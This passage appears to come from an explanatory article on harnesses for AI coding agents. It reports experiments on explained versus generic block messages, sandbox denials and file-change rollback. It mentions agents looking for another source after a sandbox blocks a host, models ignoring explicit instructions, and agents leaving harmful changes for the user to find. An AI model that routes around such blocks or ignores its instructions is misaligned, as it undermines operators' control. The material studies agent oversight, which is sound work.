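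Zheng and colleagues tested the value of an explanation more directly. They chose 38 rules from real code repositories, such as "run tests before committing", and prepared 190 short work sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. Their system, ActPlane, enforced the rules in the operating system's kernel. One version told the agent which rule it had broken and what to do instead, for example "blocked: commit without tests; run npm test first". The other returned a generic denial. The agent then had up to five more steps:

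| | With an explanation | Generic denial |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, out of 114 | 88 | 86 |
| Detected violations after which the agent complied | 97.7% | 31.4% |
| Rule-abiding sessions wrongly disrupted, out of 76 | 18 | 1 |

The two versions detected nearly the same number of violations, so most of the difference in compliance came from the message. The last row shows the drawback, wrongful disruptions, nearly all of which came from rules that were too broad. An agent that trusts a clear explanation will also obey a mistaken one, whereas an agent that receives a vague error may carry on and finish legitimate work. A harness that explains its limits therefore has to describe them accurately.

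The experiment supports explaining blocks, but it is limited evidence about sandboxes. Many of the rules concerned the order of work and came with an obvious next step. "Run the tests first" is easier to obey than "you have no network", which may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to judge the outcomes, although their own review of a sample agreed with its judgments.

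Some harnesses already give partial explanations. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the command's result includes the name of the denied host. The model can then look for another source or ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. An explanation that identifies only what was blocked makes both equally easy, so the harness should also include what is permitted, such as an allowed package mirror.

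Telling an agent about a limit doesn't enforce it. In 56 of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, the model failed to follow explicit instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, and sometimes the harness had dropped them when it shortened a long conversation. Telling an agent about limits is most useful when the operating system also enforces them, because an agent that ignores or loses the instructions then wastes time but does no harm.

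Agents can also reverse damage when they can see what their commands did. Zhong and colleagues gave agents eleven tasks in which a command secretly damaged files. YoloFS showed the agent every file each command changed and let it return to an earlier state. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the harmful changes looked like part of the job, so the agents left them for the user to find.
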